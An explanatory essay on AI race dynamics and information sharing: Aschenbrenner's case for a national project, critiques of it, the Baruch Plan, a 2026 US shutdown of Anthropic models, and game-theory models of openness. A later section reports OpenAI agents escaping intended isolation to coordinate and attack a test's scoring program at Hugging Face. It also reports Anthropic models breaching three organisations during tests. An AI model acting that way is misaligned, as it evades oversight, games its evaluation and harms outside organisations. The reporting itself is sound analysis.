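Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI systems to take over AI research within a few years, and superintelligence to follow soon after. He thought superintelligence would give its owner a military advantage that no country without it could resist, so a democracy that came second would depend on the winner's goodwill. He also feared that a dictatorship with superintelligence could make its rule permanent.

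If he is right, a treaty could be dangerous even if governments managed to negotiate one. Once AI can improve itself quickly, a secret lead of a few months might be decisive, whereas a country that secretly builds fifty extra nuclear warheads can't disarm a rival with thousands. Every government would therefore have a strong reason to cheat, and its rivals would have little time to respond.

Wide membership also makes secrets harder to keep. If each member government independently had a 2 per cent chance each year of letting a spy copy the model's weights, the risk for a project with nine members would be 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17 per cent a year. Small groups also decide faster. A president can order a halt in an afternoon, while nine cabinets might take weeks to agree on one.

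Aschenbrenner thought that with a "healthy lead" the United States could "cash in" part of it to make its systems safe, according to Rendall and colleagues, who quote him. A country in a close race couldn't do this. Washington could then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength, and other countries would eventually get a role on American terms.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It also proposed that the government offer long contracts to AI, cloud-computing and data-centre companies. Private companies still build the leading American models, so the government would have to take over those companies or hire them. Companies would also be hired under MacAskill's plan for a project with eight allies, but the allies would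 get votes.

### Safe Superintelligence Inc.

A private company can also run a closed project. Ilya Sutskever signed the Asilomar principles and later co-wrote OpenAI's 2023 proposal for an international inspectorate. After leaving OpenAI, he founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. in June 2024. On its website, the company promises "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence" (Singh, *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*). It has reportedly raised $8 billion, including $5 billion from Nvidia.

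A company that sells nothing until it has finished has no customers to please or release dates to meet, so it can avoid some of the pressure that Amodei complains of at Anthropic. But outsiders also can't tell whether its safety work is keeping up with its models, so they have to trust Sutskever's judgement and his investors' patience. People would also get no practice living with weaker versions first. Sutskever seems to take this last point seriously, as he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that he had come to put more weight on releasing AI gradually.

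### Whether superintelligence would be decisive

Two papers reply to the case for a national project. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept its main assumptions for the sake of argument and conclude that racing would still be a mistake. Rendall and colleagues also doubt some of the assumptions.

The first is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman think this would require a very fast jump in ability, because otherwise rivals could build their own systems or interfere before the leader pulled away. They think the system would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, so that a country with nuclear weapons could no longer credibly threaten to retaliate.

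Some analysts worry that AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run a missile defence that nothing gets through. The political scientist James Fearon replies that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome the available countermeasures. Nobody can settle this by experiment, and Rendall and colleagues compare people who speculate about it to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

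The assumption also applies only to superintelligence. If AGI spreads through the economy as electricity did, the countries that use it most widely will gain the most, regardless of which country built it first. Katzke and Futerman therefore think the United States can try to stay ahead in technology generally without racing to superintelligence.

### Whether a country could win without a war or a theft

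If superintelligence would be decisive, China has as much reason to fear an American project as the United States has to fear a Chinese one. Katzke and Futerman argue that China might then attack American data centres or chip factories before the project was finished, perhaps using cyberattacks or conventional weapons to try to keep the war limited. They cite a war game about an AI race in which countries that were behind regularly ended up fighting.

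They see only three ways for the United States to avoid this danger:

- China doesn't realise how important superintelligence is, in which case the United States has no rival to race against;
- the United States hides its progress, which is hard to do with huge data centres and the electricity they use;
- China thinks it has a good chance of winning, which means the race is close and nobody has time to spare for safety.

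A rival that can steal a national project's model weights has less reason to attack its facilities, but the theft would end the project's lead. To keep its lead, the project needs secrecy good enough to stop spies, which would give the rival more reason to use force.

Rendall and colleagues are less sure that anyone would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists. Cyberattacks might not do enough damage, and a government would hesitate to bomb a nuclear-armed rival over work that looked harmless. Yet the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and most of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, which China claims. People still disagree about how likely a preventive attack would be, but supporters of a national project have to assume, with little evidence, that the risk is small.

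### Whether the leader would use its lead for safety

Aschenbrenner's healthy lead has to be long enough for researchers to work out how to control superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman point out that the case for racing assumes AI will improve extremely fast, so that one country can gain a decisive advantage before others can react. Such rapid progress would leave researchers the least time to develop new safeguards and the least reason to expect old ones to keep working. Losing control would also be most dangerous with a system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces.

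Supporters can reply that a close race leaves even less time. That is true if there has to be a race, and a year's lead would be better than a week's. But the extra time helps only if the government chooses to use it for safety. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration has announced that it aims for global AI dominance and has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would pursue the goals people gave it. They also quote an older warning that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were losing to a rival.

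### Whether a democracy would stay one

Many supporters of an American project want to keep superintelligence away from dictators. Katzke and Futerman share this aim but think the project could defeat it. Whoever controlled the system, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have the same advantage over other Americans that the United States had over other countries, and could use it to stage a coup. The project would also have to work quickly and in secret, without consulting the public.

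The United States has elections and independent courts, so this doesn't show that an American victory would be as bad as a Chinese one. Developers could also try to build an AI that refuses illegal orders, as soldiers should. But designing such an AI and agreeing on the principles it should follow would take time, which a racing country would be trying to save. People in other countries can't vote in American elections, so the quality of American democracy matters less to them than to Americans.

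### Whether the rival would race anyway

Much of the case for a national project depends on the belief that China will build superintelligence whatever the United States does. The race would then be a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by racing regardless of what the other does. Katzke and Futerman argue that it is instead a *trust dilemma*, in which each country would rather hold back if it believed the other would too, because the dangers are so great.

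The table uses the scores from their example. Each number shows how good the result is for a country, given its own choice and its rival's.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 10 | 0 |
| Country races | 2 | 1 |

If the rival holds back with probability q, holding back is worth 10q on average and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q). Holding back is therefore better whenever q is more than 1/9, or about 11 per cent. With scores like these, cooperation would still make sense even if inspectors missed a lot of cheating.

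The conclusion depends heavily on the scores. Katzke and Futerman assume that states care above all about survival and that being at a rival's mercy is among the worst outcomes for them, yet in the table it is only one point worse than a race. If being left behind scored −50, a country would need to be 86 per cent sure that its rival was holding back before holding back itself. If winning alone scored more than 10, racing would be better even against a rival that was certain to hold back. Some governments may value winning alone that highly. Katzke and Futerman quote a 2024 essay in which Amodei called for democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority".

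Good inspection could provide the necessary confidence. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic because they expect a superintelligence project to need the largest data centres and to look different from civilian AI. That expectation is now doubtful, because Anthropic's most capable models in June 2026 were commercial products, and the same kinds of chips train models and serve customers. Inspectors would have to judge what a company was doing inside an ordinary-looking data centre, which could expose the commercial and military secrets that governments most want to protect.

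Whether China is racing is also in dispute. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that people connected with the United States created and promoted almost the whole story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. The US government has not consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell advanced H200 chips to China under certain conditions. This is fair evidence about the past few years, but governments can change their aims quickly and keep them secret. If the United States openly declared a race, China might change its aims in response.

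### The Baruch Plan of 1946

In 1946 the United States offered to share control of atomic weapons with the Soviet Union. That March, a group led by the officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and run all dangerous atomic plants. They didn't think inspection alone would work, because peaceful and military projects used the same materials and much of the same equipment. On 14 June Bernard Baruch, a financier serving as President Truman's delegate, presented a tougher version to the United Nations.

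Under Baruch's plan, the authority would own or manage all atomic work that could threaten world security, and would license and inspect the rest. Once this system was working and members had agreed on punishments for violators, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and give the authority its knowledge. No country could use its veto in the Security Council to escape punishment.

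Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and each would punish offenders under its own laws. The Soviet Union refused to give up its veto. It also objected that an authority with a Western majority could interfere in its economy and send inspectors across its territory, while the United States kept its bombs until it was satisfied. In July, while the talks continued, the United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll.

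On 30 December ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan couldn't work without the Soviet Union, and by 1948 the talks were deadlocked. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

The two countries could not agree on who should make the first concession, and neither trusted the other enough to risk it. But better terms might not have saved the plan. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered an urgent programme to build a bomb, and historians still disagree about whether either government really wanted an agreement.

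The same quarrel over timing could ruin a deal on superintelligence. If both countries stopped today, the one that was behind would have to accept that its rival kept better models and the knowledge of how to make them. If the leader had to give those up first, it would lose its protection against the other country cheating.

The situation also differs from 1946 in ways that make an agreement on AI more likely. Nobody has superintelligence yet, so neither country would have to give it up. The United States probably leads by only months, whereas in 1946 it was the only country with the bomb. Unlike a bomb, a superintelligence could act by itself, and a country could lose control of one it had built for its own defence. A government that believes this has a selfish reason to hold back.

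Other differences make it less likely. Governments owned the atomic plants of the 1940s, while private companies own most AI data centres and earn money from them. A spy can copy a model onto hard drives, which is impossible with uranium. Satellites can now find large buildings in closed countries, but they can't see which program is running inside.

### How the United States controlled two models in June 2026

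The United States has taken control of a frontier model without a Manhattan Project. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company received an order on 12 June barring foreigners, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) notes that this was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

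This supports the claim that one government can act faster than a committee, but it also shows what can go wrong when one does. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the danger, and that officials had offered only spoken evidence of one narrow way around the safeguards. It had reviewed a demonstration of the technique and said that other public models could find the same flaws. It supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, but through a fair and open process set out in law. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but more than 120 specialists also objected in an open letter to the department, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*.

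The order also cut off organisations using Mythos 5 for cyber defence. Clubic reports that about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries, including energy, water and health services, had been using it to look for weaknesses in their systems. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Gokkoyun, 2026) reports that the government first let "trusted" US organisations use Mythos 5 again, in late June, and then lifted the controls on both models for everyone on 30 June.

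### How allies responded

Leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, while the models were still off. They discussed a scheme under which the United States would give "trusted partners", either countries or companies, access to its most advanced models. French president Emmanuel Macron said nobody would buy American AI if they feared someone could shut it off at any moment, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. German chancellor Friedrich Merz wanted all countries to have the technology but said Europe also had to catch up, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026).

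The heads of the AI companies also attended the meeting. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei and Hassabis proposed an alliance led by the United States that would set rules for AI. Canada backed the idea, but the meeting produced nothing binding. Altman told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." Most of the leaders had no such responsibilities to cede, because the decision about Fable 5 belonged to Washington. Clubic reports that Washington turned down a request for a separate exemption.

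The European Commission said emergency measures must not discriminate against partners and called for more technological independence. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said access to AI was essential in any debate about national security and sovereignty, according to Antena 3's *După blocarea Mythos, Anthropic a oprit accesul la un nou model AI*.

In an essay for the online magazine Persuasion, Andrea Miotti, who co-wrote the MAGIC proposal, welcomed the government's new interest in the dangers of AI. But he argued that export controls do not prevent a superintelligence that nobody can control, because an American company could still build one for American customers. He wants the United States to ban superintelligence at home and then seek an international prohibition.

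### Should middle powers build their own?

The obvious answer for countries that can neither stop the United States nor rely on it is to build a frontier model themselves. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) argues that the shutdown made this case much stronger. The United States wanted to deal with a domestic security problem, and its allies lost access as "collateral damage". If the best models bring a decisive advantage and the United States can't be trusted to share them, a country must either own one or depend on the goodwill of those who do. Leicht had been sceptical of such projects and still thinks bargaining for access is the best first choice.

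Leicht doesn't think any country could do it alone. He considers the European Union, Canada and Australia the most likely members, and would keep an invitation open to Britain, Japan and South Korea, which depend more on American protection. Together they might have the money, energy and talent. But they have no leading laboratory, and the United States could encourage a member to leave by offering it data centres or an exemption from export controls. Leicht would therefore have governments commit most of their money and resources in advance, so that any member that left would lose a lot.

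The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that European researchers disagree about whether Europe should try to build its own AI models to compete with the leading ones. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wants an "Airbus moment", with joint investment in models and chips. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe can't compete with models like Mythos and should secure access to them through contracts, data-centre investments and credible threats over trade. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen says the French company Mistral has fallen far behind and Europe lacks the large data centres and power stations it would need.

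Britain faced a similar choice after the Second World War. Its scientists had helped build the atomic bomb, but a law that Truman signed in August 1946 stopped the United States from sharing atomic secrets even with its wartime partners. Britain decided to make its own bomb and tested one in 1952. In 1958 the United States agreed to cooperate again. This suggests that shutting out allies can create new developers, and that having the technology helps a country bargain for access. But a bomb remains useful for decades, whereas a middle-power AI project would have to keep paying for new models because a frontier model falls behind within months.

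Röttger's approach is cheaper and could start sooner. It would work well against a government that cared about losing AI customers. It would have been less useful on 12 June, when the American government acted within hours, apparently without considering foreign customers.

### Talks between the United States and China

After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the US government announced on 25 September 2026 that the United States and China would set up a line of communication for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios and Reuters reported. The two countries planned to hold their next exchange by November. In a statement a day later, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". According to the US, both sides agreed to the term "Super Intelligence", but Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of it.

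A dialogue doesn't limit what either country builds, and it is much less than Baruch offered in 1946. But if a swarm of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face broke into Chinese power stations, China might take it for an American attack, and a quick explanation through the incident channel could keep the two countries from fighting over an accident.

The talks could also cover safety research, which Rendall and colleagues consider more likely to succeed than joint control. They point out that the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because it didn't want the Soviets to lose control of their bombs. For the same reason, they argue, any country that learns how to control a superintelligence should want its rivals to know how too.

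## Does sharing information make a race safer?

A country that shares more than safety techniques may help its rival catch up, and a closer race leaves both countries less time for safety. Companies face a similar risk whenever they publish something.

### What developers can share

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom argued that different kinds of openness affect a race differently. Developers can share source code, scientific ideas, data, safety techniques, facts about what their systems can do, or their goals and plans, and they can share more or less of each. He noted that even the most open laboratory of the time could have gone further by letting outsiders listen to its meetings through always-on microphones.

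Much of his analysis concerns the leader's margin over its nearest rival. Sharing code and scientific ideas shrinks the margin because rivals can use them directly. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in their computing power and data, and sharing data would narrow that difference too. Facts about capabilities don't improve a rival's model, but the rival can use them to judge how hard it has to push. Sharing a safety technique doesn't change the margin unless the technique also makes models more capable. Sharing goals and plans doesn't change it either, though a rival that likes the leader's goals has less reason to fear losing.

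A developer with a small lead can't slow down for safety without risking that lead. Bostrom imagines a control method that takes six months to design, build and test after the rest of the AI is finished. A developer only two months ahead would lose its lead by doing this work. He also imagines a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. Only a developer far ahead could accept that slowdown, and only for a while.

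### Short-term gains and long-term dangers

Bostrom thinks almost any kind of openness is good in the near term. Existing code costs almost nothing to copy, so more people benefit if it's published. Over several years the effect is less clear, because companies may invest less in research if they can't profit from their ideas. But they would still have some reasons to do open research, such as keeping up with their field and attracting scientists who want to build a reputation. His best guess is that a single developer speeds up progress by publishing its basic research. He can't tell whether a rule forcing every developer to publish would do the same.

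He cares about two long-run problems: making advanced AI do what its designers intend, and getting whoever controls it to use it for the common good. A closer race makes the first problem harder. Its effect on the second is mixed. A small group is less likely to take all the benefits, which was Elon Musk's stated reason for helping to found OpenAI. But if many groups have superintelligence, they may be unable to agree on limits to other dangers, such as engineered diseases.

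Openness can also help developers keep AI under control, because it lets outsiders look for mistakes. Bostrom suggests that developers fool themselves about safety more easily than about capability. Running a program quickly shows whether a model can write one that works, but a hidden safety flaw may go unnoticed for years. Outsiders may therefore contribute more to safety research than to capability research.

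He adds that the right policy may change over time. If superintelligence is decades away, rivals will have learned anything published today long before the final stage of the race. A developer could therefore publish freely at first and become secretive later. But if it keeps that option, rivals can't rely on its promise to share the final result, and that promise was one of the main reasons to be open.

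### How a leader's margin limits its safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the danger of a close race mathematically. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

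A team gets a value of 1 if it builds a successful AI, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is *enmity*. When e is 0, the teams don't care which of them wins. When e is 1, each team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard has two options:

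- let the leader win, which is worth s(1 − e) to the laggard;
- overtake the leader by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, which is worth almost s − Δ.

The laggard gains nothing by overtaking if s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or s = 1 if Δ/e exceeds 1.

With a margin of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If enmity rises to 1, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent. Halving the margin to 0.1 would halve both safety levels. Publishing code can therefore make the race more dangerous by shrinking the margin, while a believable promise to share the benefits can make it safer by reducing enmity.

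Armstrong and colleagues compare this case with two others. In one, each team knows only its own capability. In the other, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. For two teams, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster, averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have.

| Importance of capability (µ) | Enmity (e) | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own | Teams know both |
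|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Complete ignorance is the safest state in every row. Whether teams are safer knowing about each other depends on µ and e. When µ is high, skill matters much more than skimping on safety. A team that knows only its own capability then takes risks only if it is weak, so a reckless winner is likely only when both teams are weak. When both capabilities are public, two strong teams will also take risks if their capabilities are close. When µ and e are both low, a team that can see it is far ahead can be careful, so public information is safer.

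The percentages in the table are not forecasts. They depend on several strong assumptions:

- precautions always slow a team down, although some safety research also makes a product more reliable;
- each team chooses its safety level once and can't respond to its rival later;
- the team with the highest score is certain to win;
- learning about a rival changes neither team's capability or enmity.

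The last assumption matters most for this dispute, because people who favour transparency expect it to build trust. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach. The case of complete ignorance also has little practical use now, because today's developers constantly measure their own progress. Armstrong and colleagues thought it described the AI researchers of 2013, who didn't know how hard the problem was.

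### Adding luck to the race

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model, the chance that team 1 beats team 2 is

1 / (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

where k is a team's capability minus its safety level. They call m *decisiveness*. With a lead of 0.2, a team wins 55 per cent of the time if m is 1, 77 per cent if m is 6, and 98 per cent if m is 20.

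This changes the earlier result. In the main example, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information only when m is above about 6. When luck plays a larger part, cutting corners adds little to a team's chance of winning, so two teams that know they are close have less reason to cut them. Public information also tells a weak team when it is far behind, and it may give up racing. If it knew only that it was weak, it might gamble in the hope that its rival was weak too.

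They also consider what happens if the loser's tests can cause a disaster as well as the winner's. Each team then gets less protection from its own precautions, so it takes fewer. This assumption is realistic for AI, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

Emery-Xu and colleagues support their argument with two suggestive examples from the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". American officials believed they were far behind and built missiles as fast as they could. In 1961 they learned that the United States had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues think accurate information might have prevented this buildup. By contrast, when the Soviet Union proved its ability in space by launching Sputnik, the United States, which was close behind, hurried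 to launch its own satellite within four months.

They chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases don't test it. The missile example is also as much about a lie as about secrecy. Its lesson for AI may be that boasts nobody can check are worse than either silence or reliable figures.

Nobody knows the value of m for superintelligence. Luck matters a lot early in a field. Around 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing on nuclear fission. By 1942 the American and British governments could see how a bomb might be built, and the race became more dangerous. AI developers can already predict some results of spending more on computing power, which suggests a high m. But Pachocki says in OpenAI's essay on perplexity that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear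 at each score, so luck still matters.

A narrow gap between rivals isn't always more dangerous, either. *Safety Not Guaranteed* uses another model to study when countries deploy a technology before they have learned to make it safe. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise it as finding that a wide gap is riskier when the rivals are bitter enemies, and a narrow gap is riskier when they aren't. If that is right, helping a desperate country catch up could sometimes reduce the danger.

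### When developers can see and respond

Real developers can change course when they learn what a rival is doing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. In the model, safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

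Let g be the speed of safety research as a fraction of the fastest possible AI development. Let α be how much a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β how much its rival's progress lowers them. If two equally advanced firms start level with safety research, keeping pace with it for ever is worth at least as much to them as racing for ever when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

where λ is the effective yearly rate of disaster if they race. Suppose racing would make both firms' profits grow by 10 per cent a year, and safety research moves at half the top speed of development. Keeping pace is then the better choice for both once the yearly risk from racing is above about 5 per cent.

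That doesn't guarantee they will do it, because each firm may still gain by breaking away. Firms race when the risk is low. When it is high, keeping pace is an equilibrium and racing for ever no longer is. In between, either can happen, depending largely on what each firm expects the other to do.

Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. In one version of the model, a firm's new capabilities stay hidden for a fixed time before it deploys them. If they stay hidden for six months and safety research moves at half speed, a firm that secretly races gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh therefore want companies to be transparent about the models they have built but not yet released.

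The 2013 and 2026 models describe different uses of the same information, which is why they seem to conflict. In the 2013 model, developers choose their precautions once, so knowing that a rival is close only tempts them to cut corners. In the 2026 model, they can watch each other and respond, so the same knowledge lets them punish cheating, which makes restraint possible. The newer model fits today's companies better in this respect, though it leaves out governments, staff who leak and any chance of improving safety research by sharing it. Since faster safety research favours restraint in the model, sharing safety techniques would probably strengthen the result.

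Developers who want to stop for good face a similar problem. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high risk of disaster want to stop if their rivals do, but they can't reliably tell whether a rival has stopped. This leads to a war of attrition, in which each firm keeps going and waits for the other to quit first. Better monitoring would help here too.

Sharing can also be part of a bargain. *The IAEA Solution* describes one in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The bargain can hold without an outside enforcer because each side loses something by breaking it. But when being first is very valuable, the bargain works only for some sizes of the gap between leader and laggard.

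### OpenAI's retreat from publishing

When OpenAI's founders announced the organisation in December 2015, they promised to encourage its researchers to publish papers and code, and to share any patents with the world. Within weeks, Sutskever told colleagues that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI. In emails that OpenAI released in 2024, he wrote that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI and that it was fine not to share the science, and Musk agreed.

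OpenAI became less open over several years. Its 2018 charter said it expected to publish less for safety and security reasons, but to share more research on safety, policy and standards. In February 2019 it held back the largest version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then released the model in stages, finishing in November. In 2020 it published a detailed paper on GPT-3 but did not release the weights. Its technical report on GPT-4, in March 2023, left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, for which OpenAI cited competition and safety. Sutskever told the technology site The Verge that the earlier policy of openness had simply been wrong.

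This is close to the strategy Bostrom described, of starting open and closing later. It also had the drawback he predicted, because a promise to publish gives rivals little assurance if the company can withdraw it. OpenAI still shared some of the information outsiders need most, publishing an account of GPT-4's risks along with its technical report. But it had both competitive and safety reasons to withhold the rest, and outsiders can't tell how much each mattered.

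History gives some support to the claim that shared science makes a race closer. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. OpenAI built its GPT models on it and publicly overtook Google with ChatGPT five years later. OpenAI then kept the details of GPT-4 secret, but Google and Anthropic had comparable models within about a year. They might have taken longer without the earlier papers, or less time if OpenAI had published everything, but we can't test either possibility.

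### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford University and several other institutions have measured how much the whole industry discloses. Their Foundation Model Transparency Index scores each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The indicators cover how the company built its main model, the model's capabilities and risks, and how people use it after release.

The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 40 in the third edition, published in December 2025. That edition covered 13 companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in the middle. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models.

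The researchers had added companies and changed some indicators, so part of the fall from 58 to 40 may come from a harder test. A high score also doesn't mean a company is making the race safer. Companies earn points for disclosing details of data and computing power, which could help a rival, as well as facts about harm, which help the public. IBM's high score is less surprising because its models aren't at the frontier, so it has fewer secrets that a leading developer would want. The separate indicators are more useful than the total for judging how disclosure affects the race.

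### Reports on the Hugging Face attack

Bostrom's list has no separate category for information about accidents. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July 2026 that it had been attacked, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. On 26 August OpenAI published its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI safety, published reports the same day.

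METR reported that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they aimed mainly at understanding how the test's scoring program worked, and less at stealing the answers.

Another developer can use this information to check whether its own agents have found a way to communicate, or whether its tests reward them for attacking the scoring program, but would learn very little about how to train a better model. Reports like these therefore improve safety without much changing the leader's margin, provided they omit working attack methods.

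One disclosure may also lead to others. On 30 July Anthropic announced that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, with some of the breaches dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that one company's accident led another to look for its own. If Anthropic had found and reported the April breach at once, OpenAI could have checked its own tests before July.

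### OpenAI's perplexity figures

In November 2026, OpenAI published perplexity scores for its base models since GPT-3.5, including one it hasn't released. The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that leading laboratories usually treat such data as trade secrets. Pachocki accepted that the scores would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

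A rival could learn a few useful things from the figures, although they don't show how to build a better model. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved very quickly in 2026. Pachocki attributes most of the recent gains to long-term research and investment in computing power, and a smaller part to automation. A rival that had given up on large gains from pretraining now knows that they are possible. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention the danger that merely proving something can be done may increase competition.

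Microsoft responded with its own figure, a log-perplexity of 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's test data, which it used with permission. That is about the same as the score for the model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the two are directly comparable because both companies divide text into tokens in the same way. Each company now has a better idea of the gap between them. In the 2013 model, that knowledge could tempt both to cut corners, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model, it could help them agree to slow down and notice if the other didn't.

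OpenAI argues for the second possibility. It says it increasingly has to make important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies apply comparable standards, and that its pause in September hurt its competitive position. From a perplexity score, OpenAI could learn how advanced a rival's model was, but not how carefully the rival had tested it. It would need to know both to judge whether it would lose its lead by being cautious.

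Mowshowitz and Ajeya Cotra of METR want other companies to publish their scores too. Anthropic may have a legal reason to wait, because it recently sold shares to the public and Mowshowitz says the restrictions on what it can tell investors last until 14 December. He also quotes its listing documents, in which Anthropic tells investors that the call to pace the frontier in Amodei's essay "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

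### Who should learn what

Bostrom noted that developers might choose whom to tell about their work. People who trust experts may want to tell only scientists and officials about new capabilities, because they fear a public argument would produce more anger than understanding. People who favour direct democracy reply that the stakes are too high to leave the decision to programmers, chief executives and officials. Developers can also share different information with different audiences.

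The table gives the policy that the evidence seems to favour near the frontier, where rivals could put a discovery to use at once.

| Information | Rivals | Inspectors | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and training methods | Withhold | Full access | General description |
| Training data | Withhold most | Full access | Sources and known gaps |
| Safety techniques | Share after checking that they don't add dangerous abilities | Full access | Share, except working attacks |
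| Capabilities, including unreleased models | Disputed | Full access | Test results and broad trends |
| Accidents | Share quickly | Full records | Share causes and harm |
| Goals, plans and conditions for pausing | Share | Share, with evidence | Share |

Older code adds little to what rivals already have, so a developer can usually publish it without making the race closer, although open weights carry their own risk of misuse. Some safety techniques also make a model more useful, so a developer deciding whether to share them has to weigh the gain in safety against a smaller lead over rivals. Bostrom favours openness about safety only if it doesn't reveal too much else.

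The dispute is mainly about whether to tell rivals how capable the newest models are. As a compromise, each developer could give its figures to the same outside evaluator, which would tell the others only whether anyone had passed an agreed limit. Developers could then detect cheating without learning exactly how close their rivals were. They would have to trust that the evaluator would keep secrets and had seen every model. The public would learn less than it does from OpenAI's figures, so the evaluator would also need to publish broad trends.

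### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Most of the evidence on capabilities comes from models whose results change with their assumptions, and from a few cases where nobody knows what would have happened otherwise. Comparing open periods with secretive ones won't settle the question either. Rendall and colleagues expect racing to cause secrecy. If they're right, secretive periods would look dangerous even if secrecy did no harm.

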